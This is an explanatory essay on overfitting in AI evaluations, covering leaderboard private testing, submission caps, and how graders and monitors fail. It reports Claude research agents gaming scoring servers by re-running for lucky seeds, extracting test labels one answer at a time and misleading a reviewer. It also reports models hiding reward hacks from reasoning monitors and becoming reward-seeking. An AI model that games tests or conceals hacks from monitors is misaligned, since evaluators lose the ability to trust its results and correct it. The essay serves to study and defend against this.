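The private testing on Chatbot Arena broke no rule. *The Leaderboard Illusion* identified the variants, which ran under anonymous names, by sampling the site's comparisons between January and March 2025. It found 27 from Meta, 10 from Google and none from academic laboratories. Meta had another 16 variants on the site's ranking for image tasks, for a total of 43.

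The researchers, several of whom work at the AI company Cohere, also tried the practice. They submitted two identical copies of one model, which received ratings of 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. Two versions of a larger model received 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. Private testing supplied user prompts as well as scores, so each query revealed some of the test items. Cohere's share of the prompts rose from 5.9 per cent with one variant to 19.4 per cent with three.

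LMArena, which operates the site, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It objected to the claim that private testing could raise a rating by 100 points. The paper's summary gives that figure for 10 variants, though its text gives about 50 points for 20. The 100-point figure came from a simulation in which the authors chose how widely the variants differed. LMArena put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said it would fade as new users voted. It also said that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any developer could have such models tested as far as capacity allowed, and that it had tested nine for Cohere.

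LMArena also pointed out, correctly, that the two identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals. A difference of 17 points is unremarkable when the intervals extend about 20 points either side. But this does not answer the objection, because a developer who can choose between two equally good copies will keep the one that scored higher by chance. The reply about new votes is stronger, because votes cast after the choice are independent of the luck that decided it, so the inflated rating drifts back towards the true one. An evaluator with a fixed holdout has no new items to correct a score in this way.

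*The Leaderboard Illusion* recommended publishing every score and limiting each developer to a small number of private variants at once, for example three. However, the site, now called Arena, still lets developers test several variants "subject to our system's constraints" and withdraw a variant before its test is complete, according to its policy of 30 April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*. If a model was tested privately before its release, its score counts as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. This corrects the winner's curse but doesn't address what developers learn from the conversations that Arena shares with them.

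### Caps and other limits in 2026

Recent competitions combine caps with hidden scores and new test items to limit overfitting. In ARC Prize, a contest in which AI systems solve abstract puzzles, entrants had received about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks by 2024, according to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026), and the organisers acknowledged a risk of overfitting. By the transcript count, even ten exact scores on 100 tasks leave a margin of 50 points. The 2025 contest switched to a harder set of puzzles, ARC-AGI-2. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports 15,154 entries from 1,455 teams, about ten per team, and a best private score of 24 per cent.

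ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* for 2026 bases its running standings on what it calls semi-private tasks and chooses the winners using a separate set of private tasks. The organisers also test AI companies' models on semi-private tasks. Under ARC Prize's rules for those tests, the companies agree not to retain the tasks, and the organisers monitor the gap between public and semi-private scores. A shrinking gap can mean that the semi-private tasks have leaked or that developers have overfitted to them, but the gap will also shrink if models come close to solving both sets.

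AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* describes a daily submission cap. Entrants in that contest, which is separate from ARC Prize, write code that uses a fixed computing budget to estimate how neural networks behave.

| Competition or ranking | Limits in 2026 |
|---|---|
| White-Box Estimation Challenge, phase 2 (closed 17 October) | 10 submissions per team per day, down from 50 in phase 1 |
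| ARC Prize, ARC-AGI-2 track on Kaggle | Standings from semi-private tasks; winners from private tasks, scored at the end |
| ARC Prize tests of companies' models | No retention of tasks; a new benchmark version about once a year |
| Arena | No fixed number of private variants; scores preliminary until new votes arrive |

ARC Prize also requires entrants to publish their code before they receive official private scores, which lets others check how a solution works. Rate limits still let submissions add up over time. The White-Box challenge's cap of ten a day allows a team to make 300 in a month.

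### Why safety tests are harder to protect

The reassuring results come mostly from contests with thousands of test items, while many safety benchmarks have a few hundred. They also concern accuracy levels at which an error of 1 percentage point hardly matters. If a model's true misbehaviour rate is 2 per cent, though, the same error can halve the reported rate.

A stable ranking also offers little reassurance, because a safety evaluation usually has to decide whether a rate is below some limit. The best CIFAR-10 model stayed in first place on the new images, but its error rate rose from 1.6 to 4.5 per cent. A developer with the same results on a safety test would have met a 2 per cent limit on the old items but had more than twice that rate on the new ones. Harder images probably caused most of the rise, so a stricter query budget would not have prevented it.

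The largest difference between Kaggle contestants and developers seeking approval is what they gain from overfitting. A contestant who overfits the public items risks a fall in the final ranking, as the Higgs team found. A developer benefits from every point of overfitting if approval depends on the same holdout that produced the earlier scores. The evaluator can recreate Kaggle's incentive by withholding some prompts and scoring them once, after the developer has committed to a final model. With 400 prompts, withholding half widens the margin of error on the final score from 6.8 points to 9.6, but that margin holds however the developer used the answers from the other half.

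## When the querier is an AI research agent

Most Kaggle contestants did far less damage than the scores they received would have allowed. There is less reason to expect this of AI research agents, because they can submit at any hour and will carry out tedious attacks that few people would bother with. In two Anthropic studies from 2026, Claude agents improved training methods by submitting to a scoring server. In the first, the agents picked lucky runs and extracted test labels, and the researchers found that limiting submissions did little to stop this. In the second, the researchers relied on several other protections, and the agents' improvements largely carried over to tests the agents had never queried.

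### Nine agents and unlimited submissions

In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, asked whether agents could find better ways to train a strong model when its only teacher is a weaker one. The problem stands in for a future in which people supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The strong model had 4 billion parameters and the weak one 0.5 billion, and the main task was to predict which of two chat responses people preferred. The score was the "performance gap recovered":

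PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (student's accuracy if trained on correct labels − teacher's accuracy).

If the teacher is right 60 per cent of the time and the student could reach 80 per cent with correct labels, a student that reaches 75 per cent has a PGR of 0.75.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6, which shared their findings and code, then reached 0.97 in five days. The agents worked for 800 hours in total, at a cost of about $18,000. The researchers had removed all labels from the agents' workspaces. To get a score, an agent sent its predictions for the test items to a remote server, which returned the PGR. Agents could do this any number of times.

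The 0.97 therefore comes from the same test items that guided the search, and Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their test set had in effect become a validation set. Results on other tasks are better evidence of how widely the methods work. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method scored 0.94 on checking mathematics and 0.47 on checking code. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the results on code worse. When the researchers tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training system, the gain was half a point, which was within the noise. The agents had found methods that worked beyond the original test, but the 0.97 was a poor guide to how widely.

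### How the agents gamed the score

Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of the ways the agents gamed the score. When they patched the environment, the agents found new ones.

Some of the gaming consisted of overfitting to the test set. A random seed sets the chance elements of training, such as the order of the examples, so the same method scores slightly differently with each seed. In an extreme case, an agent trained models with many seeds, kept the one that scored best, used it to train the next generation and repeated the process. Lucky choices in one generation could carry over into the next.

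Agents also extracted labels by changing one answer at a time. They estimated how uncertain they were about each item, then extracted the labels of the five most uncertain ones. This saves queries, since an agent gains nothing by checking an answer that is already right.

Other tricks exploited the tasks themselves. In mathematics, an agent noticed that the most common answer to each problem was usually correct. On the coding task, agents grouped solutions by which AI model seemed to have written them and worked out which groups were more often right. They also wrote tests and ran the code, which revealed the labels without the weak teacher. Shortcuts based on patterns in the data also worked on the study's second set of test items, which came from different sources or were harder, so testing on new items may not expose them. Anthropic detected and disqualified the entries that used these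 hacks.

### Why the agents could live with a cap

The evidence on submission caps is two sentences from Wen and colleagues, who write that caps suppressed the gaming only when they were very strict, for example about 10 submissions over hundreds of hours of work. Under any practical cap, they report, the agents budgeted their submissions more carefully and "the same hacks still appear".

They do not report which other caps they tried, how many runs they made under each, or whether the limit of 10 submissions applied to each agent or to the whole team. They also do not report how many gaming attempts occurred with and without a cap, or how much the agents gained by gaming under a looser cap. That gain matters more to an evaluator than whether the attempts continued.

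Simple arithmetic makes the claim plausible. An agent can extract five labels with six submissions, which fits within a cap of 10. The gain from picking lucky seeds grows slowly with the number of tries. Among equally good candidates with independent errors, the best of 10 scores 1.5 standard errors too high on average, the best of 100 scores 2.5, and the best of 1,000 scores 3.2. Cutting the cap from 1,000 submissions to 100 therefore removes less than a quarter of the gain. Running code to find out whether it works requires no submissions.

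A cap limits how many labels an agent can extract. With 100 submissions, an agent that changes one answer at a time can learn at most 99 labels. The same hack can therefore appear under a cap but do much less harm, and the two sentences don't show whether that happened.

A cap strict enough to change the agents' behaviour also makes their work harder. If nine agents shared 10 submissions over 800 hours, each would see about one score. Even that cap would give only a weak worst-case guarantee, because the bound from counting possible transcripts leaves a margin of error of 19 points for 10 exact scores on 1,000 items.

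### About 150 methods on 200 items

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents a task closer to a real safety evaluation. The agents had to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small open models, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals). For each kind, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, each with about 30 minutes of computing time, to try to raise the scores on three to five benchmarks (hill-climbing).

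There was no fixed cap on submissions, but the time limits loosely limited their number. The best result for each kind of misbehaviour was the best of roughly 150 scored methods. The benchmarks averaged about 200 items. For a model that scores near 50 per cent, the standard error on 200 items is 3.5 points. If all 150 methods were equally good and their errors independent, the highest score would be 2.65 standard errors too high on average, or about 9 points.

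The agents' score was the share of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score that they had closed. If the untrained model scores 50 per cent, a gain of 9 points closes 18 per cent of the gap. The real effect was probably smaller, for two reasons. The score combined several benchmarks, and averaging four of equal size would halve the error. The methods also resembled one another (on sycophancy, 98 per cent of them used the same basic technique), so luck affected them in similar ways.

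The best methods closed from 26 per cent of the gap on sycophancy to 96 per cent on reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing what the user wants. Luck could explain a sizeable part of the sycophancy result, but not of the reward hacking result. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the best of so many noisy scores biases the result upwards.

### Several tests with different roles

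Because any score that guides a search becomes less reliable, the researchers gave each test a separate role:

| Test | What the agents learned from it | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Three to five hill-climbing benchmarks | A combined score and a score for each benchmark | Guide the search and rank the methods |
| Three tests of general ability | Pass or fail | Disqualify methods that damage the model |
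| One held-out benchmark | Nothing | Check the top-ranked method; choose among the leading methods |
| An audit with Petri | Nothing | Test the chosen method |

Petri is an open-source tool in which one AI model invents scenarios and talks to the model under test, and another grades the conversation. The researchers chose which method to audit by its score on the held-out benchmark, so that score was no longer an unbiased measure of the method. The audit avoided this bias because no choice depended on its results. To avoid the same bias in the held-out results they reported, the researchers used the method that ranked first on the hill-climbing benchmarks.

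The agents submitted a trained model instead of a list of predictions, so they could not just reverse one answer and see how the score changed. They knew which benchmarks they were trying to improve on, but never saw the test items or learned which benchmark was held out. The held-out data belonged to a separate user account on the machine, and the operating system prevented the agents' account from reading it.

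Before training a model, an agent also had to write a short paper explaining the method. The system then froze the text, so the agent could not revise the explanation to fit the result. A monitor, itself a Claude model, read the code and rejected any method that used benchmark data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model. Another monitor checked that the code matched the paper. The evaluator scored only the exact code that had been approved.

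An agent can overfit a benchmark using scores alone, so Chen and colleagues overstate when they write that an agent that never sees the test items "cannot overfit a benchmark". Exact scores on four benchmarks of 200 items reveal about 31 bits per submission, or 4,600 bits over 150 submissions. That is so much information that the transcript count gives no guarantee. The main reason to trust the results is therefore the tests that the agents could not query.

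### What carried over to other tests

The top-ranked method beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark for all ten kinds of misbehaviour. The methods chosen for the audit also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They reduced the misbehaviour in almost every comparison in the Petri audits.

Training against a single benchmark was much less successful. One team of agents tried to reduce prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in the material it is processing. Its best method closed 70.9 per cent of the gap on the one benchmark that guided the search, but only 2.0 per cent on a second benchmark and −11.9 per cent on a third, where the model became worse. Three teams that each worked on a single jailbreak benchmark had a similar result. Their best methods made almost no difference, on average, to the measures they had not trained against.

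A query budget would probably not have solved this problem. The methods had adapted to one benchmark's style of question, so they would also have scored well on a larger sample of such questions. Only benchmarks of a different kind showed that the improvement was narrow.

The audits also suggest that the last part of the search achieved little. Chen and colleagues audited four methods from different points in the ranking for deception and four for prompt injection. On Petri's scale from 1 to 10, where lower is safer, the worst-ranked method for deception scored 8.1, one near the middle scored 5.4 and the winner scored 5.7. For prompt injection, the scores were 7.8, 2.5 and 2.1. If this pattern holds generally, an evaluator could stop the search much earlier and lose little safety, but eight methods are too few to show that it does.

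A separate monitor read the records of all 1,601 methods, including the agents' written reasoning. A Claude model then reviewed the suspicious cases and confirmed cheating in 39, or 2.4 per cent. In 26 of these, the agent had re-run the same model in the hope of a better score, which one agent described as "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In 10 cases, an agent made training data that copied a benchmark's format, and in 8 it tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. Some cases fell into more than one group. Only one of the 39 reached the top three in its ranking, and it was a lucky re-run of a method that already worked.

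The 2.4 per cent figure includes only the cheating that the monitor caught. In its summary of the study, Anthropic is "cautiously optimistic" that the monitor caught most of it, because the model's attempts still tend to appear in its reasoning, but warns that this may not be true of future models. Chen and colleagues add that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

In two further experiments, agents used Petri itself as the score while improving models with 32 and 72 billion parameters. These experiments had no separate final test of the same kind. They also show that a search can select a model that barely passes a check. To prevent agents from making a model look safe by refusing everything, the researchers rejected any model that refused significantly more harmless requests than the original. The winner among 227 scored versions of the larger model passed this check by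 0.001 on a ten-point scale, and Chen and colleagues say this margin contains real measurement noise.

### Comparing the two studies

The April study casts doubt on relying on query caps alone, although its evidence is thin. In the August study, agents made many submissions and still produced improvements that held up elsewhere. That study does not show which protection was responsible, because the researchers never removed the monitors or the frozen papers to see whether cheating increased. Comparing the two studies does not settle this either, because they used different tasks and different Claude models. The teams also overlapped, so the August study is not an independent check on the April one.

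The tasks in the August study were also unusually easy to score. Another version of the paper has a more cautious title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). Chen and colleagues cite *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) for the warning that automated researchers are more dangerous where success depends on human judgement, because people may miss the researchers' errors.

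No published study appears to have repeated the comparison of caps. The closest evidence is in *AutoMark* (Gloaguen, Staab and Vechev, 2026), where agents designed watermarks, hidden signals that let a detector recognise AI-written text. The first agent in each series was told it had four submissions, and each later agent was told it had one. Gloaguen and colleagues found that this led to more creative designs and less fine-tuning of settings, which supports the idea that very small budgets change what agents do. But each new agent could read all the earlier results, and the evaluator scored 52 designs in total. A cap of one submission per agent does not protect a holdout if later agents can use what earlier ones learned.

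### Giving agents less feedback

*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) provides the main evidence that agents often overfit very little. Bertran, Roth and Wu had Claude agents improve models on eight datasets, with a neutral instruction to try a range of approaches. Even after up to several hundred rounds with ordinary scores, results on the queried data stayed close to those on data the agents had never queried. Most of the validation sets had 5,000 to 50,000 items, far more than the benchmarks in the August study.

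The agents then received a single bit instead of the score, indicating only whether the new model beat the previous best. They did as well as before, or slightly better, on all eight datasets. With a limit of 50 queries and seven improvements, the basic guarantee for the last model has a margin of 4.7 points on 5,000 items and 23 points on 200 items. An evaluator can therefore withhold exact scores without much reducing honest agents' performance, but a small benchmark still cannot support a strong guarantee.

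Overfitting also depended on the agents' instructions and access to data. When Bertran and colleagues gave agents the validation items and told them to maximise the score "at all costs", 38 of 102 recorded models scored more than 10 per cent better on those items than on the separate data. To detect this, the researchers gave a fresh agent the training data and a description of the method of at most 128 tokens (words or pieces of words). If the fresh agent could not match the original score, the original model had probably exploited the validation items. This check caught all 38 overfitted models and wrongly flagged 6 of the other 64.

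*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) combined limited feedback with a stricter test for each improvement. In each of 200 rounds, an AI model proposed up to eight changes to a classifier and learned only which change, if any, the evaluator had accepted. The evaluator's test became stricter as the number of possible decision histories grew. Every change accepted under this method was a real improvement, whereas up to 20.7 per cent of those accepted under other methods were not. The final classifier performed within 0.04 points of the best alternatives.

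This method also needs a large test set. Suppose the evaluator has accepted three changes before round 100, and the new model and the current one give different results on a tenth of the items. With 2,000 items, the new model must be about 6 points better to pass. With 200 items, it cannot pass even if it does better on all 20 items where the two differ.

### Keeping the final test secret

The remaining protection is a test that the agents never query. *AIRA_2* (2026) attributes some of the overfitting in research agents to using one validation set for both the search and the final choice. In Gallego's *Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026), three AI models wrote fast programs for graphics processors, and the system kept a new version whenever its score improved. Nobody told the models to cheat, but 16 of the 53 programs that improved on the search settings did not improve on a held-out setting.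 Two of the 16 had no room left to improve, and most of the others contained code tuned to the search settings.

These were narrow tasks with clear rules. *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) found reward hacking about ten times more often in open-ended research tasks than in tasks like these.

The instructions for three of Gallego's tasks mistakenly revealed the held-out setting. Some models then wrote special code for that setting and passed the final test. When Gallego removed the information and reran the tasks, all four cases of such code disappeared. An evaluator should therefore keep the final test's items and what it covers secret, and should not return the test's result to agents that will continue the search.

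## Allow for mistakes in the grader

Every margin of error so far is for the difference between two scores from the same grader: the score on the holdout and the score the model would get on new prompts of the same kind. If the grader is wrong, both scores are wrong. Suppose a model misbehaves on 10 per cent of requests, and the grader misses 70 per cent of the harmful responses but never flags a harmless one. The model will then score about 3 per cent on any holdout. With a million prompts, the score will be within 0.14 points of 3 per cent with 95 per cent probability, even though the true rate is 10 per cent.

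If t is the true rate, m the share of harmful responses that the grader misses and f the share of harmless ones that it flags, the expected score is

s = t(1 − m) + (1 − t)f.

An evaluator who has compared the grader with human labels can estimate m and f, then solve for t. This correction works only while the model's responses resemble the ones that people labelled. A developer who revises the model after each score can lower s by reducing t, which is the aim, or by raising m. In the example, raising m from 70 to 85 per cent halves the score to 1.5 per cent, even though the model misbehaves as often as before.

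### Selecting models with a test or training on it

How much to trust a pass from an imperfect test depends on how the developer searched for a model that passes. Alignment researchers have debated this using an example. In it, one training idea in ten produces an aligned model, meaning one that pursues what its developers intend. A test passes 90 per cent of aligned models and fails 90 per cent of misaligned ones. Out of 1,000 ideas, 100 produce aligned models, of which 90 pass, and 900 produce misaligned models, of which 90 also pass. A model that passes therefore has a 50 per cent chance of being aligned.

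This remains true if the developer tries one new idea after another, discards every model that fails and stops at the first pass. Each try has an 18 per cent chance of passing, so the search takes five or six tries on average. However many tries it takes, the model that passes is a random draw from all the models that would pass, and half of those are aligned. The chance that a misaligned model has passed rises from 9 per cent after one try to 31 per cent after five, but the chance that an aligned model has passed rises equally.

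The result changes if the developer keeps revising a failed model until it passes. If every misaligned model that fails has a close relative that passes, a model that passes has only a 10 per cent probability of being aligned, the same as an untested model. Penalising the model during training for failing the test would probably have the same effect.

A cap on submissions per idea gives results between these extremes. The table assumes that revisions never change whether a model is aligned, and that the test's errors are independent across revised versions and occur at the same rates.

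| Submissions allowed per idea | Chance that a misaligned model passes | Chance that a model that passes is aligned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 50% |
| 2 | 19% | 37% |
| 5 | 41% | 21% |
| 10 | 65% | 15% |
| 20 | 88% | 11% |
| No limit | 100% | 10% |

These figures are for a developer who revises a failed model without knowing why it failed. A developer who learns why could disguise the problem in fewer tries. An evaluator with an imperfect test should therefore set a stricter limit on revised versions of one model than on models that come from new ideas.

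Selection cannot make up for a poor test. If only 1 per cent of ideas work and aligned models are twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, passing raises the odds that a model is aligned from 1:99 to 2:99. A model that passes has about a 2 per cent chance of being aligned, even if every idea is fresh.

One objection is that training ideas are not independent. The same community produces them, and alignment may be easy for most of them to achieve or hard for nearly all. Suppose there is an even chance that 19 per cent of ideas work or that only 1 per cent do, which averages 10 per cent. A model that passes on the first try has a 50 per cent chance of being aligned, as before. But ten failures in a row make the 1 per cent case more likely, so a model that passes on the eleventh try has only a 25 per cent chance of being aligned. The evaluator therefore needs to know how many models failed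 before one passed.

Developers also usually use earlier scores to choose what to try next, instead of searching at random, and aim for the highest score rather than just a pass. Defenders of selection reply that ordinary machine learning uses validation scores the same way and overfits surprisingly little. The Kaggle results support this claim about overfitting, but they do not resolve the concern about grader mistakes, because Kaggle computed its public and private scores by the same rule.

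A further objection is that training on a test can sometimes be better than holding it back. By Bayes' rule,

odds of alignment after a pass = odds before the test × P(pass | aligned) / P(pass | misaligned).

In the original example, the odds before the test are 1 to 9 and the ratio is 9. Training on the test may lower the ratio, but it may also produce more aligned models. If training made the test useless but raised the share of aligned models to 60 per cent, the developer would do better than the 50 per cent from selection. If the ratio fell only from 9 to 3, training would do better than selection if it made more than 25 per cent of models aligned. This could happen if models cannot yet fake the test early in training and the values they acquire at that stage tend to last.

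A developer who can afford only one training run has an 18 per cent chance of passing in the example, and might gain more by using the test to improve that run. Developers can also use a good test on experimental models they will never release, to learn which training ideas to abandon.

These are good reasons for a developer to train on some safety tests, but weaker reasons for an evaluator to allow training on the test that decides approval. Both sides of the debate accept that training on a test makes it a worse measure, and the evaluator can't independently check whether the share of aligned models rose enough to compensate. The developer can train on its own tests while the evaluator keeps a different one for approval.

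### How hard a search presses on the grader

A search that chooses among a model's responses can also exploit the grader's mistakes. Researchers measure how far such a search has moved the model by the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*. For each response, they take the natural logarithm of how many times more likely it is under the new model than under the original, then average over the new model's responses. The result is in nats. Best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses and keeps the one with the highest score, takes N queries and moves the model by at most ln N − (N − 1)/N nats.

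The divergence grows slowly with N, but the chance of finding a rare mistake in the grader grows much faster. The last column of the table assumes that one response in 10,000 is flawed but gets top marks from the grader.

| Responses drawn | Divergence in nats | Chance of selecting a flawed response |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 8.2 | 63% |
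| 60,000 | 10.0 | 99.8% |

Random noise in the grader does less harm than a flaw of this kind. If each score is the response's true quality plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions, the real gain in quality is a fixed fraction of the apparent gain in score, and that fraction is one half when the variances are equal. Searching harder therefore wastes some effort on noise but never makes the result worse.

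With a learned grader, the result can get worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this using a reward model, an AI model trained to predict which of two responses people prefer. Because human labels are expensive, a reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for the human judges. Its labels trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, which served as the graders. As the search pushed a grader's score up, the score from the large model first rose and then fell. For best-of-N sampling, the curve was

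R = d(α − βd),

where R is the gain according to the large model, d is the square root of the divergence, and α and β depend on the grader. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data for up to 1,000 responses, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

The gain is largest at d = α/(2β) and disappears at twice that distance, where the divergence is four times as large. If best-of-100 sampling gave the largest gain, losing all of it would take about 5 million responses, so simple selection approaches that point slowly.

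Training the model with reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring responses more likely, also produced a rise and then a fall. The model's divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. Reinforcement learning needed more divergence than best-of-N sampling to produce the same gain or the same damage, so Gao and colleagues warn against using divergence to compare methods. Penalising divergence during training did not raise the achievable gain and had much the same effect as stopping earlier.

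The problem also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a model directly on people's preferences, and found that the formula used for reinforcement learning also fitted these results. Correcting for the model's tendency to write longer answers did not prevent the decline.

A later study asked how much search a grader can withstand, given the amount of data behind it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved that under a simplified model, where the quality of responses follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the true gain is at most

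σ√(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

Here K is the divergence, M is the number of comparisons used to train the grader, and p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds ln(pM), further search cannot raise this limit and may start to exploit the grader's mistakes, so Aouad and colleagues recommend letting K grow in line with ln(pM). Taken literally, this would allow 6.9 nats, or the best of about 2,700 responses, for 10,000 comparisons and p = 0.1. The theory gives only the rate at which K should grow, so an evaluator should not treat this figure as a safe limit.

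Their experiments used a judge with 70 billion parameters, graders with 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 8,192 responses per prompt. As the number of comparisons, M, rose from 600 to 300,000, the largest true gain closely followed √(ln M). For the smallest grader, a plain logarithm fitted almost equally well, but either way the gain grows very slowly with more data. By the square-root formula, 500 times as many comparisons increase it by only about 40 per cent.

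### Training makes every graded sample a query

During reinforcement learning, the training algorithm receives a score for each response and uses it to adjust the model. A run of 1,000 steps with 1,000 graded responses each makes a million queries. Even if each query returned only "pass" or "fail", the transcript count would require about 35 million holdout prompts to keep the margin within 10 points.

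Developers normally train on their own prompts, so they don't need to query the evaluator's held-out prompts during training. But a developer with a copy of the evaluator's grader, such as a publicly available judge, can train against it without using any of the query budget. The evaluator must therefore restrict access to the grader as well as to the prompts.

Training can hide the behaviour that a grader is meant to catch. Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to a model's written reasoning. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes the effect in a small training run that was not part of any production model. Words related to hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning, while hacking-associated features of the solutions became 26 per cent more common. The share of hacks that the model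 did not mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2 per cent at the start to 36.4 per cent at the end. If the features track the number of hacks, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled.

In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before. This suggests that the penalty made the model stop mentioning them in the other run, although the comparison covers only two runs. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) uses the case to explain why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The same caution applies to monitors like those in Anthropic's August study, which read agents' reasoning for signs of cheating. If a developer trains on the monitor's verdicts, agents may learn to cheat without mentioning it.

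Training may also teach a model to satisfy graders in general. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a study by OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, defines a model as reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. Ordinary tests cannot detect this when the grader rewards what the developer wants, because a model seeking reward then behaves the same way as a model trying to do what the developer wants.

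The researchers separated the motives by giving two copies of a model opposite beliefs. One copy learned from thousands of invented documents that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other learned the reverse. Both copies were then given coding tasks they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

| Version of OpenAI's o3 model | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
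|---|---|---|
| Early in reinforcement learning | 40% | 24% |
| Late in reinforcement learning | 87% | 9% |

Over the same training, the model also sided more with the grader, on average, across 14 coding evaluations about style. Its behaviour changed comparatively little when the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership. This is evidence that training specifically increased the influence of graders. The versions tested came from a run without safety training, and the trend varied in strength between tasks, so the numbers may not apply to released models.

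Højmark and colleagues argue that such a model may do well on safety evaluations but behave differently when it expects no grader. A query budget for the final evaluation cannot undo this behaviour, because the model learned it from other graders during training. New holdout prompts would not reveal it either if the model can tell that someone is grading its responses.

### What repeated and separate judges can repair

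Many safety evaluations use an AI model as the grader, because people cannot read every response. *A Coin Flip for Safety (2026)* tested four of these graders against 6,642 human labels of responses to jailbreak attacks. The labels covered four open models, 100 harmful requests and five attack methods. On a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, the graders were on average only slightly more accurate than a coin flip. Adjusting the threshold for calling a response harmful would not have helped much. For responses from one of the attacked models, a grader called JailJudge had AUC scores between 0.48 and 0.64, where random guessing gives 0.5.

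These results do not mean that the judges are wrong about half of all responses. People labelled only responses that another judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful, which left out the plain refusals that are easy to judge. All four judges also date from 2024, and newer ones may do better. By the paper's counts, people rated only 1,437 of the flagged responses as harmful, so nearly four in five of StrongREJECT's alarms were false. (The paper's percentages reverse the two groups, but its description of the ratings supports the counts.)

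False alarms accumulate when an attacker tries many times, because the usual measure counts an attack as successful if the judge flags any of its responses. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless response in 1,000, an attack that produces 1,000 harmless responses has a 63 per cent chance of being counted as successful. The researchers corrected for this by multiplying each attack's success rate by the judge's *precision*, the share of flagged responses that people also consider harmful. In one comparison, this correction moved best-of-N sampling from the highest success rate to the lowest.

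They also recommend collecting several flagged responses for each request instead of stopping at the first. If 22 per cent of flagged responses are really harmful and the judge's errors are independent, the chance that at least one is harmful is 71 per cent with five responses and 92 per cent with ten. In practice, a judge that misclassifies one response to a request may well misclassify the others, so an evaluator may need more responses to reach these probabilities.

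Taking the majority verdict from repeated runs of the same judge reduces only errors that vary between runs. If a judge errs at random 10 per cent of the time, a majority of three runs errs 2.8 per cent of the time and a majority of five 0.9 per cent. If the judge always misgrades a certain style of response, the majority verdict will be wrong too.

Separate judges could help more if they made different mistakes. In the example with one aligned model in ten, passing a second independent test of the same quality would raise the probability of alignment from 50 to 90 per cent. But real judges often make the same mistakes. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the average of several judges' scores did not clearly match human ratings, and on some requests the judges were almost unanimous but wrong. When the other three judges were all wrong about a response, the remaining judge was right only 17 to 30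 per cent of the time, compared with more than half the time overall.

Keeping a separate judge out of training is not a complete defence either. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that judges that reason before giving a verdict trained better models than those that don't. But with enough training, an 8-billion-parameter model learned to write responses that fooled much stronger judges, including GPT-4.1.

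Evaluators can improve the judge itself. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, reports that the choice of prompt template alone can change a judge's resistance to manipulation by up to 40 percentage points. It also describes a known trick in which a response earns credit with only the opening words of a solution. Judges trained on examples of this trick almost never fell for it. This is good evidence that known faults can be fixed, but a developer who can keep submitting may find others.

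Another option is to test only behaviours that judges handle well. In the coin-flip study, keeping the 41 of 100 requests that were easiest to judge raised the judges' average accuracy from below 60 per cent to 70 per cent. Part of that gain may be luck, since the researchers chose the requests by how accurately the judges had scored them. The evaluation also no longer covers the requests they removed.

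People need to read a sample of the final model's responses to catch errors that the judges share. If they check 300 randomly chosen responses that the grader accepted and find none harmful, the evaluator can be 95 per cent confident that at most 1 per cent of the accepted responses are harmful, provided the people classify the responses correctly. The evaluator should draw this sample only after the developer has committed to a model.

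## Estimate how many queries an outside attacker needs

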